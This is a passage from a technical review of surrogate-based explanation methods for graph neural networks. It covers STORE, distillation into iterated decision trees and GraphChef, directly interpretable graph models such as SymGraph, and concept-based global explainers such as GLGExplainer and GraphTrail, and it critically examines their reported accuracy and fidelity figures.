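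According to *Heuristic Methods are Good Teachers to Distill MLPs for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), such a student can at best output the teacher's average prediction over all cases that share the features visible to the student. If those features determine the hidden ones, as p determines q in the example above, this average equals the teacher's prediction. Perfect agreement may therefore mean only that the data are redundant.

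Matching a teacher's outputs also does little to constrain how a student computes them. Chen and colleagues point out that two students can match the same logits and still arrange nodes differently in their hidden layers. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares the components of a language model with those of its distilled student. One component of the student performs the functions of two in the teacher. The teacher also has a component that makes it more likely to repeat the last item of a sequence when it should give the next one. The student has no corresponding component, so an explanation of the student would miss this source of error in the teacher.

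### What masking does to a network

If distillation leaves out masked graphs, they can be added, but a trained network may behave erratically on them. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced STORE, demonstrates this on BA-2motifs, a set of 1,000 graphs that each contain one of two motifs, a house or a five-node ring. The researchers trained a GCN on ordinary graphs, where every edge has a weight of 1. They then lowered the weights of the motif edges and the other edges separately and measured the accuracy at each combination.

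The GCN's accuracy was high only when the motif edges and the other edges both had weights close to 1. In one example, it classified a graph correctly, but setting the motif edges to 0.9 and the others to 0.3 made it predict the wrong class. An ideal explanation would assign similar weights, keeping the motif and weakening everything else.

The graphs left over by an explanation can be very unlike the training data. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, note that the expected explanation for a mutagenic molecule, its NO₂ group, has only two edges, while the average molecule in MUTAG has about 31. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) reports that an accurate, frozen graph network steadily lost accuracy as a growing share of each graph's edges was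 replaced with random ones. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to unfamiliar graphs, because random replacement can also destroy the pattern that determines the label.

This affects GNNExplainer and DnX differently. GNNExplainer relies on the original network's gradients, so the network's erratic behaviour on weighted graphs can send the search in the wrong direction. DnX searches on the linear surrogate, so its search goes smoothly, but the masked-graph gap may be large.

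### How STORE trains its surrogate

STORE prepares its surrogate for weighted edges in several rounds:

1. Train an explainer, such as PGExplainer, on the original network. Use it to rank the edges in each training graph, and mark the top 90 percent as explanatory.
2. Make a copy of each graph with new edge weights between 0 and 1. Draw the weights of explanatory edges from a bell curve with a high mean and those of the other edges from a bell curve with a low mean.
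3. Train a surrogate network to predict the correct labels of both the ordinary graphs and the weighted copies.
4. Train the explainer again, this time on the surrogate. Then repeat the process from the marking of edges onwards, first with the top 70 percent and then with the top 50 percent.

STORE starts with large subgraphs because they differ least from the graphs the original network was trained on. Each new surrogate is trained on weighted graphs before the explainer searches for a smaller subgraph.

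The bell curves are Gaussian distributions cut off at 0 and 1. STORE fixes the distance between the two means and sets the width so that an explanatory edge gets a lower weight than a non-explanatory edge only once in a thousand draws. For means 0.5 apart, this gives a standard deviation of 0.114. The lower mean is drawn at random between 0.23 and 0.27, and the higher one lies between 0.73 and 0.77.

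Unlike a distilled model, this surrogate is another three-layer GCN, no smaller or simpler than the original, and its loss uses the true labels instead of the original network's outputs. The first explainer depends on the original network, but the training after that rewards correct answers even where the original network was wrong.

### Results with STORE

STORE's developers trained ten networks from different random starts and explained each one. The table shows the average AUC for ranking motif edges, plus or minus one standard deviation, for two of the five explainers they tested. Benzene, Alkane-Carbonyl and Fluoride-Carbonyl are sets of molecules with known explanations.

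| Dataset | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer with STORE | PGExplainer | PGExplainer with STORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.515 ± 0.107 | 0.528 ± 0.108 | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.758 ± 0.232 |
| MUTAG | 0.707 ± 0.086 | 0.720 ± 0.057 | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.774 ± 0.189 |
| Benzene | 0.604 ± 0.029 | 0.595 ± 0.026 | 0.541 ± 0.204 | 0.662 ± 0.152 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.650 ± 0.042 | 0.686 ± 0.026 | 0.778 ± 0.237 | 0.801 ± 0.227 |
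| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.640 ± 0.018 | 0.647 ± 0.019 | 0.784 ± 0.031 | 0.802 ± 0.020 |

The largest gain was for PGExplainer on MUTAG, from 0.533 to 0.774. STORE slightly lowered the scores of GNNExplainer on Benzene and of MixupExplainer, which combines explanations with parts of other graphs, on MUTAG (from 0.799 to 0.783). Across all five explainers, STORE raised the average in 23 of 25 comparisons for the GCN and 23 of 25 for GIN.

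Most of the gains are small. For the GCN, the median gain is 0.024, and in all 25 comparisons the change is smaller than the standard deviation of the explainer without STORE. Such a consistent direction would be unlikely if STORE had no effect, but the comparisons share datasets and networks, so they aren't independent. Separate results for each network would be more informative, since much of the spread may come from differences between the ten networks.

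A test by STORE's developers casts some doubt on why the method works. They trained a surrogate on graphs with completely random edge weights, regardless of which edges the explainer had marked. If unfamiliar weights were the whole problem, this should have helped too, but PGExplainer scored 0.631 on BA-2motifs, 0.513 on MUTAG and 0.763 on Fluoride-Carbonyl, slightly worse than with no surrogate. The benefit seems to depend on giving high weights to the edges that the explainer already favours, which may teach the surrogate to rely on those edges whether or not the original network did. Alternatively, completely random weights may obscure the motifs and make the surrogate harder to train.

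This concern is more serious on MUTAG, where the original GCN remained accurate even when the motif edges had low weights and the other edges had high ones. STORE's developers suggest that the GCN may have been using the background of the molecule. After training, the surrogate was accurate over a wider range of weights, especially when the motif edges were strong and the rest weak. The developers count this as an improvement because the surrogate now focuses on the motif. But if the original network used the background, an explanation based on the motif is wrong about that network. The rise from 0.533 to 0.774 may partly reflect a shift from the background to the motif.

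### Must two accurate networks share an explanation?

STORE justifies explaining the surrogate by proving a proposition about two-class tasks. It states that the original network and the surrogate have the same explanation, except in cases with zero probability, if three conditions hold: each graph has only one valid explanation, that explanation is stable, and both networks are nearly as accurate as the best possible classifier.

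The proposition builds on a theorem by Zheng and colleagues, who distinguish between explaining a task and explaining a classifier. A subgraph explains the task if it contains nearly all the graph's information about the correct label, and it explains a classifier if it contains nearly all the graph's information about the classifier's prediction. Neither implies the other in general. For example, a classifier that ignores its input is trivial to explain, however complicated the task. The theorem connects the two for classifiers whose error is close to the lowest possible.

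Stability requires that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation. Zheng and colleagues list BA-2motifs among the datasets that meet this condition, but it seems not to. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, so adding that edge to a graph with a ring turns the ring into a house. The new graph still contains the whole ring, so under stability its explanation should still be the ring, but the correct explanation is now the house. The condition would hold if an explanation had to include every edge between its nodes, but Zheng and colleagues allow any subset of edges.

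Uniqueness is doubtful for houses too. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that a house's triangle or square predicts the class almost as well as the whole house. Uniqueness also fails in the example of papers and datasets, where p and q each determine the label. If that label is correct, both models in the example are perfectly accurate but have different explanations.

The accuracy condition is also hard to meet. The theorem applies only when a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error by less than nine times that lowest error. On BA-2motifs the motif determines the label completely, so the lowest possible error is zero and the theorem doesn't cover any imperfect classifier, including the GCN, which had a test accuracy of 93.4 percent.

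The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the task has only one explanation and concludes that each classifier has only one. A subgraph that explains a classifier's predictions may leave out information about the correct labels, and the less accurate the classifier, the more it may leave out. At the 77.1 percent test accuracy of the GCN for MUTAG, the limit that Zheng and colleagues derive allows the subgraph to miss at least 78 percent of the information in an evenly split yes-or-no label. So even if the task has only one explanation, a classifier could have an explanation that is far from explaining the task.

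Experiments on other models also suggest that accurate models often have different explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) used four attribution methods to compare neural networks and found that networks with similar performance may rely on different features. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) studied sets of models, including graph neural networks, that predict actions in driving scenes about equally well. It warns against assuming that each prediction has a single true rationale.

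### Does STORE's surrogate preserve the original's behaviour?

Since the proposition's conditions are so restrictive, the direct comparisons between the two networks are better evidence. STORE's developers made them on ordinary, unweighted test graphs:

| Measure | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the original GCN | 93.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Test accuracy of the surrogate | 92.6% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
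| Agreement between the two | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Agreement if their errors were independent | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Overlap of their top-ranked edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The accuracies are nearly the same, but on MUTAG the surrogate predicts a different class for about one test molecule in five.

The surrogate and the original network agree well above the rate that independent errors would produce, but any two GCNs trained on the same labels will probably make some of the same mistakes on difficult graphs. A better baseline would be a second GCN trained in the ordinary way from a different random start. If it agreed with the original just as often, the surrogate would be no closer to the original than any other GCN trained for the task.

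The overlap between explanations is also hard to interpret, because the STORE paper doesn't specify how many edges were compared. Two random selections of half the edges overlap by 50 percent on average, and two random selections of 90 percent of the edges overlap by 90 percent. STORE uses both sizes in its rounds. If the comparison used the larger size, the 89.7 percent overlap on BA-2motifs is no better than chance.

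A small change to the loss would bring STORE closer to distillation. STORE could train its surrogate to predict the class that the original network assigns to each unweighted graph, and use the same target for the graph's weighted copies. The surrogate would then be trained on weighted edges, but not to correct the original's mistakes. It might still learn to make the same predictions from different edges than the original uses, since the explainer would still choose which edges get high weights.

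## Can a graph neural network be distilled into decision trees?

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, and the results on the way to a leaf form a rule that a person can read. Trees can express conditions such as "a house or a wheel, but not both", which a linear surrogate can't. However, an ordinary tree needs a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, and a node in a graph can have any number of neighbours in no particular order. Researchers have therefore kept the layers of the graph network and put small trees into each one.

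### Why one ordinary tree is a poor fit

One workaround is to compute facts about the neighbours beforehand and add them to the row. *GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024) tried this with node degrees as a baseline for its own method. For predictions about whole graphs, the row held the number of nodes of each type, and one version added the number of nodes of each degree. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

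| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Ordinary tree with degrees | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 43 | 86 | 97 |
| Tree-Cycles | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| BA-2motifs | 50 | 82 | 100 |
| Infection | 43 | 43 | 98 |
| Mutagenicity | 71 | 72 | 81 |
| PROTEINS | 74 | 71 | 70 |
| BBBP | 83 | 83 | 81 |

In Infection, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, which can't be determined from the node's own features or degree. On PROTEINS (proteins labelled as enzymes or not) and BBBP (drugs labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain), the ordinary trees did slightly better than GIN. Counts of a protein's parts apparently predict whether it is an enzyme about as well as the network does. But this shows only that the labels can be predicted without the links. A GIN trained on PROTEINS may still use the links, in which case a tree without access to them would misdescribe it.

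One could instead give the tree a column for every possible edge. Le and Weber (2026) prove in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that the tree then becomes enormous even for a simple question, such as whether a graph with n nodes has a path of at most two steps from node 1 to node n.

Their proof considers only graphs in which every edge touches node 1 or node n. The answer is no if the direct edge is missing and each of the n − 2 other nodes lacks at least one of its two possible links to nodes 1 and n. Three of the four possible states of those two links block the route, so the answer is no for a share ½ × (3/4)^(n−2) of these graphs. The questions leading to a leaf where the tree answers no must rule out the direct edge and at least one specific link for every other node, or at least n − 1 edges in total. Only a share 1/2^(n−1)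 of the graphs lack a given set of n − 1 edges, so one leaf can't cover more than that. Dividing the first share by the second shows that the tree needs at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, or about 280 million for 50 nodes.

Message passing solves the same problem in two rounds. It starts by marking node 1, and in each round it applies one simple rule at every node, marking the node if it has a marked neighbour. The lower bound applies to trees that test one edge per question. If the input had a column for the number of two-step paths between nodes 1 and n, a tree would need only two questions, but someone would have to know in advance to add that column.

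### Le and Weber's positive result

Le and Weber also prove that distillation can succeed, but in their theorem the original model is a large network of any kind, and the surrogate is a graph network that uses a decision tree as its update rule. The theorem doesn't cover turning a trained graph network into ordinary trees.

It extends *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adsera, 2024), which gives a polynomial-time method for distilling networks into ordinary trees. That method uses the network's hidden activations as well as its outputs, and it is faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from examples or queries. One could apply it to a graph algorithm by writing all the rounds as one big tree, but the running time is exponential in that tree's depth. If the rule for a single round is a tree of depth r and there are l rounds, the big tree can have depth on the order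 of r^l. With r = 3 and l = 3, the depth can be around 27.

Le and Weber avoid this by searching for the small tree that every round repeats. They assume that if the graph algorithm is run with any single path that starts at the root of this tree as its only rule, the result equals some weighted sum of the large model's activations. They test short paths for this property, extend the ones that pass, and assemble them into a tree.

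The running time still grows with 2^(nrl), where n is the number of nodes, r the number of rounds and l the tree depth, so the method is efficient only for a fixed graph size, a constant number of rounds and shallow trees. Le and Weber's experiments used graphs of six nodes and six rounds, which makes 2^(nrl) equal to 2^72 for trees of depth two. They ran a simplified version of the algorithm. At depth two, the large model was 100 percent accurate and the distilled one about 75 percent. At depth three, the figures were 100 and about 90 percent, and at depth five, 79 and about 67 percent. Testing more paths barely improved accuracy. In one run at depth two, the search tested every candidate path and the distilled model was 75.7 percent accurate, so most of the loss probably occurs when the algorithm selects and assembles the pieces.

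### Iterated decision trees

In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) fit small trees to each layer of a trained graph network and call the result an iterated decision tree.

The questions in these trees come from C², a logic that has only two variables but can count. A typical statement is that a node v has more than one neighbour w with some property U. A formula can describe more distant nodes by reusing its variables. After moving from v to w, it can use the letter v again for the neighbours of w. Each move corresponds to one round of message passing, which also reaches only direct neighbours. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that graph neural networks can compute every classifier expressible in C². The reverse isn't true, since a network can check whether a node has more red than blue neighbours, which C² can't express.

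In matrix notation, let U be a column with a 1 for every node that has the property. Then AU gives each node's number of neighbours with the property, and the question "do more than n neighbours satisfy U?" becomes AU > n. Other questions count the node itself, or the node together with its neighbours, and the last layer counts over the whole graph. Pluska and colleagues also allow percentages, such as "more than half of the neighbours satisfy U", because a GCN scales its sums by the number of neighbours. With percentages, the trees can express properties that C² can't, but they still can't compare the number of red neighbours with the number of blue ones.

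To fit the trees for one layer, Pluska and colleagues run the trained network on all training graphs and record every node's hidden vector after that layer. They build a table with a row for each node and a column for each available count, and use the hidden vectors as the prediction target. A standard algorithm then grows a tree of depth at most two, choosing questions that put nodes with similar hidden vectors into the same leaf. They repeat this with random subsets of the columns, so each layer has several trees.

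Every leaf becomes a new yes-or-no property of nodes, which the next layer can count just as it counts the original features. Sets of leaves also become properties, because a set can express "or". A tree with k leaves has 2^k such sets, most of which are useless, so Pluska and colleagues start with the single leaves and repeatedly merge the two sets with the closest predictions. This gives 2k − 1 sets. The last set contains all the leaves, so every node has this property, and counting the neighbours that have it gives a node's degree. In the final layer, the target is the class that the network predicts for the whole graph.

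### One layer on a four-node graph

Pluska and colleagues illustrate a layer using a graph with four nodes, v0 to v3, and the edges v0–v1, v0–v2, v1–v2 and v1–v3. Nodes v0 and v3 have property U. Suppose each of the network's hidden vectors has one entry, shown in the table, and the tree can use only the number of neighbours with U.

| Node | Has U | Hidden value | Neighbours with U | New property: not exactly one neighbour with U | Neighbours with the new property |
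|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | yes | 0.2 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| v1 | no | 0.3 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| v2 | no | 0.9 | 1 | no | 2 |
| v3 | yes | 0.1 | 0 | yes | 1 |

The question AU > 0 separates v0 and v3 (hidden values 0.2 and 0.1) from v1 and v2. The question AU > 1 then separates v1 from v2. The three leaves stand for no neighbours with U (average hidden value 0.15), exactly one (0.9) and more than one (0.3). The merging step joins "none" with "more than one" because their averages are the closest. This gives the property "not exactly one neighbour with U", which holds for every node except v2.

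A tree in the next layer can test whether a node has more than one neighbour with this new property, which is true of v1 and v2. Written out in full, the condition is that the node has more than one neighbour that does not have exactly one neighbour with U. This condition depends on nodes two steps away, although each tree counts only direct neighbours. The example also shows why deep formulas soon become hard to read.

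### Accuracy and agreement

Pluska and colleagues tested the method on the real datasets PROTEINS, AIDS (2,000 molecules labelled by their activity against HIV) and BZR (405 molecules labelled by how strongly they bind to a certain receptor). They also used BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on how many of three shapes (a house, a wheel and a grid) a graph contains, and random graphs of 13 nodes that they labelled with their own formulas. Under ψ1, a graph is positive if some node has fewer than four or more than nine neighbours. Under ψ2, it is positive if, for more than half of its nodes, more than half of the neighbours have more than six neighbours themselves.

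All figures are percentages. Unlike the agreement figures for DnX, they were measured on graphs that the models hadn't seen in training. "Label trees" are iterated decision trees that Pluska and colleagues trained on the true labels, without any network.

| Dataset | GCN accuracy | Distilled trees' accuracy | Label trees' accuracy | GCN's agreement with GIN | GCN's agreement with distilled trees | GCN's agreement with label trees |
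|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 92 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| BZR | 81 | 79 | 81 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| PROTEINS | 72 | 73 | 71 | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| BAMultiShapes | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| ψ1 | 88 | 93 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 85 |
| ψ2 | 81 | 94 | 99 | 86 | 83 | 81 |

The GIN is a useful baseline for the distilled trees because Pluska and colleagues trained it separately, on the true labels. On BZR, the GIN agrees with the GCN on 90 percent of molecules, while the trees distilled from the GCN agree with the GCN on only 80 percent. The GIN also agrees with the GCN more often than the trees do on PROTEINS, ψ1 and ψ2. For a new BZR molecule, the GIN would therefore be a better guide to the GCN's prediction than the distilled trees would.

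Distillation contributed little on BZR, where the label trees reached 79 percent agreement without any information from the GCN. The one-point difference from the distilled trees is about four molecules, and the figures varied by five or six points between test sets. The distilled trees also scored lower than the GCN on this dataset in macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight (0.65 against 0.73), a weakness that accuracy does not show.

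With two classes, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the number of mistakes they share can be calculated from their error rates and how often they disagree. On BZR, the GCN is wrong on 19 percent of molecules, the distilled trees are wrong on 21 percent, and the two disagree on 20 percent. Both are therefore wrong on (19 + 21 − 20)/2, or 10 percent, which means the trees reproduce about half of the GCN's mistakes. By the same calculation, the GIN, which is wrong on 20 percent, shares about three quarters of them. On ψ1, the distilled trees share between 5 and 6 of the GCN's 12 percentage points of error, and the label trees share less than one. So distillation did pass on some of the GCN's mistakes there, though fewer than the GIN shared with it.

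### When the surrogate corrects its teacher

On the AIDS dataset, the distilled trees were 99 percent accurate, compared with 92 percent for the GCN. One of the trees used a single test, whether the molecule has more than 12 nodes. Pluska and colleagues know of no graph network or explanation method that had found this rule before. They note that methods like GLGExplainer, which build their formulas from subgraphs, can't easily express it.

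The rule is much less useful as a description of the GCN. The trees are wrong on about 1 percent of the molecules, so they can share at most about an eighth of the GCN's mistakes, and more accurate trees could share even fewer. For example, if the GCN puts a molecule with 20 atoms into the class that the rule reserves for small ones, the rule can't explain why, because it predicts the opposite class.

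The GCN may not even be able to apply the rule. In the version Pluska and colleagues define, the last step before classification averages the vectors of all nodes. A graph made of two separate copies of a 10-atom molecule has the same average as one copy, so the network must give both graphs the same class, although they fall on opposite sides of the 12-node threshold. If the GCN in the experiments used the same averaging step, it can't count atoms and can only pick up indirect signs of size.

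*Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned* (Sarkar and Paul, 2026) distinguishes rule extraction, which describes what a network has learned, from rule discovery, which looks for what it has failed to learn. The paper's method discovers rules by testing which simple ones predict a trained network's errors. On ZINC, a set of molecules with a numerical target, it found a penalty for rings of more than six atoms, which is part of the formula that defines the target. The 12-node rule looks like a discovery of this kind, because it is useful mostly in the cases that the GCN got wrong.

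Pluska and colleagues wanted an interpretable classifier for the data and used the network as guidance, so none of this counts against their method as they intended it. For them, trees that beat the network are a success. One version of the method trains the final layer on the true labels. They also conclude from the agreement figures that the trees seem to work in a fundamentally different way from the networks.

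The formulas need careful interpretation even as descriptions of the data. On BAMultiShapes, one distilled tree classified every test graph correctly. It assigns a graph to the class with exactly two shapes if more than 31.2 percent of its nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours and more than 14 nodes have at most one. No shape appears in this rule, which works because attaching houses, wheels and grids changes the distribution of node degrees in a predictable way. The GCN agreed with the distilled trees on 99 percent of these graphs, but this agreement doesn't show whether the GCN detects shapes or relies on degrees, as the tree does.

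The formula-labelled graphs have a known answer. Pluska and colleagues recovered a formula equivalent to ψ1, but probably from trees that used the true labels rather than by distillation alone. An equivalent formula would be 100 percent accurate, and the purely distilled trees averaged 93 percent with a standard deviation of only 2 points. For ψ2, which nests one count inside another, they found only a more complicated formula that approximates it. The network may have been part of the problem, since its own accuracy on ψ2 was only 81 percent, and trees that used the true labels reached 99 percent while the distilled ones reached 94.

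### Training a network that trees can replace

GraphChef changes the network before training so that decision trees can later replace its parts. The approach first appeared as *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022).

The hidden vectors of an ordinary network can take infinitely many values, so a small tree can reproduce them only roughly. GraphChef's network instead puts each node into one of a few states, such as 5 or 10. It uses the Gumbel-Softmax, a function that pushes a vector towards a single 1 with zeros elsewhere and still allows training by gradient descent. Adding up the neighbours' vectors then counts the neighbours in each state. Each layer computes a node's next state from only its current state and these counts.

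After training, Müller and colleagues run the training graphs through the network and record each part's inputs and outputs. They then fit a tree to each part's records and replace the part with that tree. A tree can test which state a node is in, how many of its neighbours are in a given state, and whether more of them are in one state than in another. Iterated decision trees can't make this last comparison. In the Negative evidence dataset, where the label depends on whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, GraphChef was 100 percent accurate and an ordinary tree was 51 percent accurate. A pruning step then removes tests that don't improve accuracy on held-out data, which shrinks the trees for real datasets by about 84 percent on average.

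The table shows how much accuracy (in percent) each step costs. The trees are those before pruning.

| Dataset | Features per node | GIN | Network with states | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0 | 87 | 90 | 88 |
| Mutagenicity | 14 | 81 | 79 | 75 |
| Pubmed | 500 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| Cora | 1,433 | 87 | 82 | 69 |
| Citeseer | 3,703 | 77 | 70 | 61 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 128 | 68 | 68 | 28 |

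Müller and colleagues attribute the losses on citation networks to the number of features. On Cora, the first tree has to sort papers into 10 states, and with 100 leaves it can test at most 99 of the 1,433 words. But OGBN-Arxiv has fewer features than Pubmed and a far larger loss, so there must be another cause. OGBN-Arxiv has 40 classes, and the network used 50 states, so a tree with 100 leaves has only two per state on average.

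On Cora, the trees are 13 points less accurate than the network they replace, so the two must classify at least 13 percent of the papers differently. One likely reason is that errors build up from one tree to the next. Müller and colleagues fit each tree to states that the network produced, but in use each tree receives the previous tree's output, which may already be wrong. Iterated decision trees avoid this mismatch because each new layer trains on the properties that the earlier trees produced.

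The disagreement doesn't matter if the trees make the predictions themselves, which is how Müller and colleagues present GraphChef. Its rules, which they call recipes, can be quite informative. REDDIT-BINARY contains discussion threads whose nodes are users, and the task is to tell question-and-answer forums from general discussions. The recipe for this task gives a rule that importance scores for one thread could not convey. The trees first sort users into inactive ones (at most 3 neighbours), active ones (4 to 45) and central ones (more than 45). They then classify a thread as questions and answers if it has at least 15 users who are either inactive and exchange comments with two or more central users, or active or central and exchange comments with at most two active users.

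The recipes also provide examples of the benchmark problems described earlier. On BA-2motifs, the trees check for at least five house nodes and classify everything else as a ring. On Tree-Cycles, the root is the only node in the binary tree with degree two, so a node next to nodes of degree two is almost certainly in a ring. The trees use this to identify ring nodes without checking the whole ring. GraphChef's importance scores recovered only 84 percent of the ring nodes there, even though the trees classified nearly every node correctly.

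Müller and colleagues also found that several papers use the name MUTAG for the 4,337 molecules of the Mutagenicity dataset. The original MUTAG has only 188 molecules, all of which contain an NO₂ group, so the group can't separate the two classes. A set of trees that mostly counts degrees reached 89 percent accuracy on the original dataset.

GraphChef can't explain a conventional network that is already trained, because its trees depend on the states. One could train a GraphChef network to imitate the conventional one, but the distillation error would add to the loss from converting the GraphChef network to trees.

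### Why not train an interpretable model directly?

If the aim is an accurate model that people can read, a neural network may not be needed, and the results of Pluska and colleagues support this objection. Their label trees were at least as accurate as the distilled trees on every dataset in the table except PROTEINS, where they were two points behind. The network seemed to help in a mixed version that used the GCN's hidden vectors for the inner layers and the true labels for the last one. This version reached 83 percent accuracy on BZR and 74 percent on PROTEINS, two and three points more than the label trees. Those gains are smaller than the variation between test sets, and Pluska and colleagues suggest that iterated decision trees could have merit without a network.

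Other researchers have built decision trees for graphs directly, without distilling them from a network. *TREE-G* (2022) gives decision trees tests designed for graphs, which the tree evaluates as it goes along. The paper proves that these trees can express more than ordinary trees, even ordinary trees given precomputed structural features, and reports that its trees often outperform graph neural networks.

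*Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymGraph, which goes further and drops message passing. For each node, SymGraph identifies the shape of the surrounding subgraph and groups its structurally interchangeable positions. It counts the features in each group, such as carbon atoms, and a decision tree for that shape uses the counts to sort the node into a leaf. The shape and the leaf together form a pattern. SymGraph counts how often each pattern occurs in the whole graph, and either another decision tree or a random forest (a vote among many trees) predicts the class from these counts. The table compares test accuracies in percent.

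| Dataset | GCN | GIN | SymGraph with a tree | SymGraph with a forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 70.7 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| PROTEINS | 71.1 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 78.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| NCI1 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 84.7 |
| BBBP | 86.1 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

The forest version beats GIN on all five datasets, but Geng and colleagues call it a "gray-box" model because nobody can follow a vote among many trees as one rule. The single-tree version is readable but trails GIN by 0.6 to 4.4 points on the three molecular datasets, so readability still comes with a small loss of performance. SymGraph is also fast, taking about 350 seconds on Mutagenicity without a graphics processor, while GIN took about 1,300. Its patterns for that dataset included aromatic nitro groups and three-membered rings, which chemists already associate with DNA damage.

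The networks in such comparisons can be weak. On BAMultiShapes, Geng and colleagues' GCN reached 70.7 percent, while Pluska and colleagues' GCN, which had an additional normalisation step, reached 99 percent. A tree that beats one GCN may therefore lose to a better-trained one. The datasets are also mostly small, with few features per node, and GraphChef's results on Cora and OGBN-Arxiv suggest that trees do much worse on other kinds of data.

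An interpretable design does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Some graph networks explain themselves by selecting a subgraph before they classify, and others compare the input with stored prototypes. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) reports that earlier work has shown both kinds can give unfaithful explanations. Decision trees are less prone to this problem because the rule a person reads is the computation that produces the prediction.

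Direct training is therefore a serious alternative for someone who can still choose the model. It doesn't help explain the past decisions of a network already in use. On BZR, for example, the label trees and the GCN are both 81 percent accurate, but they classify about one molecule in five differently.

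## Do rules distilled from a network correspond to real graphs?

In the iterated decision trees of Pluska and colleagues, each condition is a count that a reader can check on any graph. Chemists usually think in larger pieces, such as a nitro group or a ring, so a formula about those pieces would be easier for them to use. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail distil such formulas from networks that classify whole graphs. Both fit the formula to learned concepts, which exist only as vectors or trees, and then choose a subgraph to illustrate each concept. The formula may therefore agree with the network even if the version the reader sees, with subgraphs in place of concepts, does not.

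### Formulas over learned concepts

GLGExplainer, which Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, starts from explanations of single predictions:

1. Run PGExplainer on every graph, drop the edges with low scores, and keep each connected piece that remains.
2. Train a small graph network to turn each piece into a vector of ten numbers, and group the pieces around a few learned vectors called prototypes. Each group is a concept.
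3. List the concepts that occur in each graph, and train another small network to predict the original network's class from this list.
4. Write down the combinations of concepts for which this small network predicts each class. They form the formula.

GLGExplainer illustrates each concept with the piece whose vector is closest to the concept's prototype. But Azzolin and colleagues measured agreement with the network in the third step, which uses the concepts without searching a graph for the illustrated piece. On test graphs, agreement was 96 percent for BAMultiShapes and 81 percent for Mutagenicity.

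GLGExplainer's formula for BAMultiShapes also reproduces a mistake by the GCN, which put every training graph with all three shapes in the class for graphs with exactly two.

GraphTrail, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), doesn't need PGExplainer. Its concepts are computation trees. A node's computation tree has the node at the root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours below them, and so on for L levels. The vector that an L-layer network computes for a node depends only on this tree. A dataset has at most one tree per node, so it has far fewer trees than subgraphs.

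GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values, which measure how much each tree contributes to the network's performance. An evolutionary search then combines the top trees with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" into a short formula that matches the classes the network predicts. GraphTrail illustrates each tree with the most frequent neighbourhood that produces it.

Different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree. Without node features, a node in a triangle and a node in a six-node ring both have two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, and so on. A formula that requires this tree holds for both rings, but the illustration shows the reader only one. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the illustrations with other subgraphs that have the same trees would not change fidelity.

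### Agreement on the subgraphs that readers see

Armgaan and colleagues tested GLGExplainer when its formula has to work with the illustrated subgraphs. Agreement fell from 62 to 53 percent on Mutagenicity, from 57 to 49 percent on NCI1, and from 48 percent to zero on BAMultiShapes. One cause was that groups mixed different kinds of subgraph. In one run on the original MUTAG dataset, five random members of a group included four different kinds.

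Even the 62 percent on Mutagenicity is well below the 81 percent that Azzolin and colleagues reported. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the gap to PGExplainer's public code, which used only molecules containing NO₂ or NH₂ groups. When all training molecules were used, the local explanations became more varied and GLGExplainer did worse.

Armgaan and colleagues didn't report the same test for GraphTrail. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, applied a similar one to both methods and called the result data-grounded fidelity. For each test graph, they search for the illustrated subgraphs and evaluate the formula for each class. If exactly one formula holds, its class is the prediction. If none or several hold, the prediction counts as wrong. The metric is

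Σ w · [predicted class = network's class] / Σ w

The sums run over the test graphs, the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the weight w depends on the class the network predicts, so that a rare class still affects the score. Suppose the network puts 80 molecules in one class and 20 in the other. A formula that always predicts the larger class agrees with the network 80 percent of the time, but its data-grounded fidelity is 50 percent if the two classes have equal total weight.

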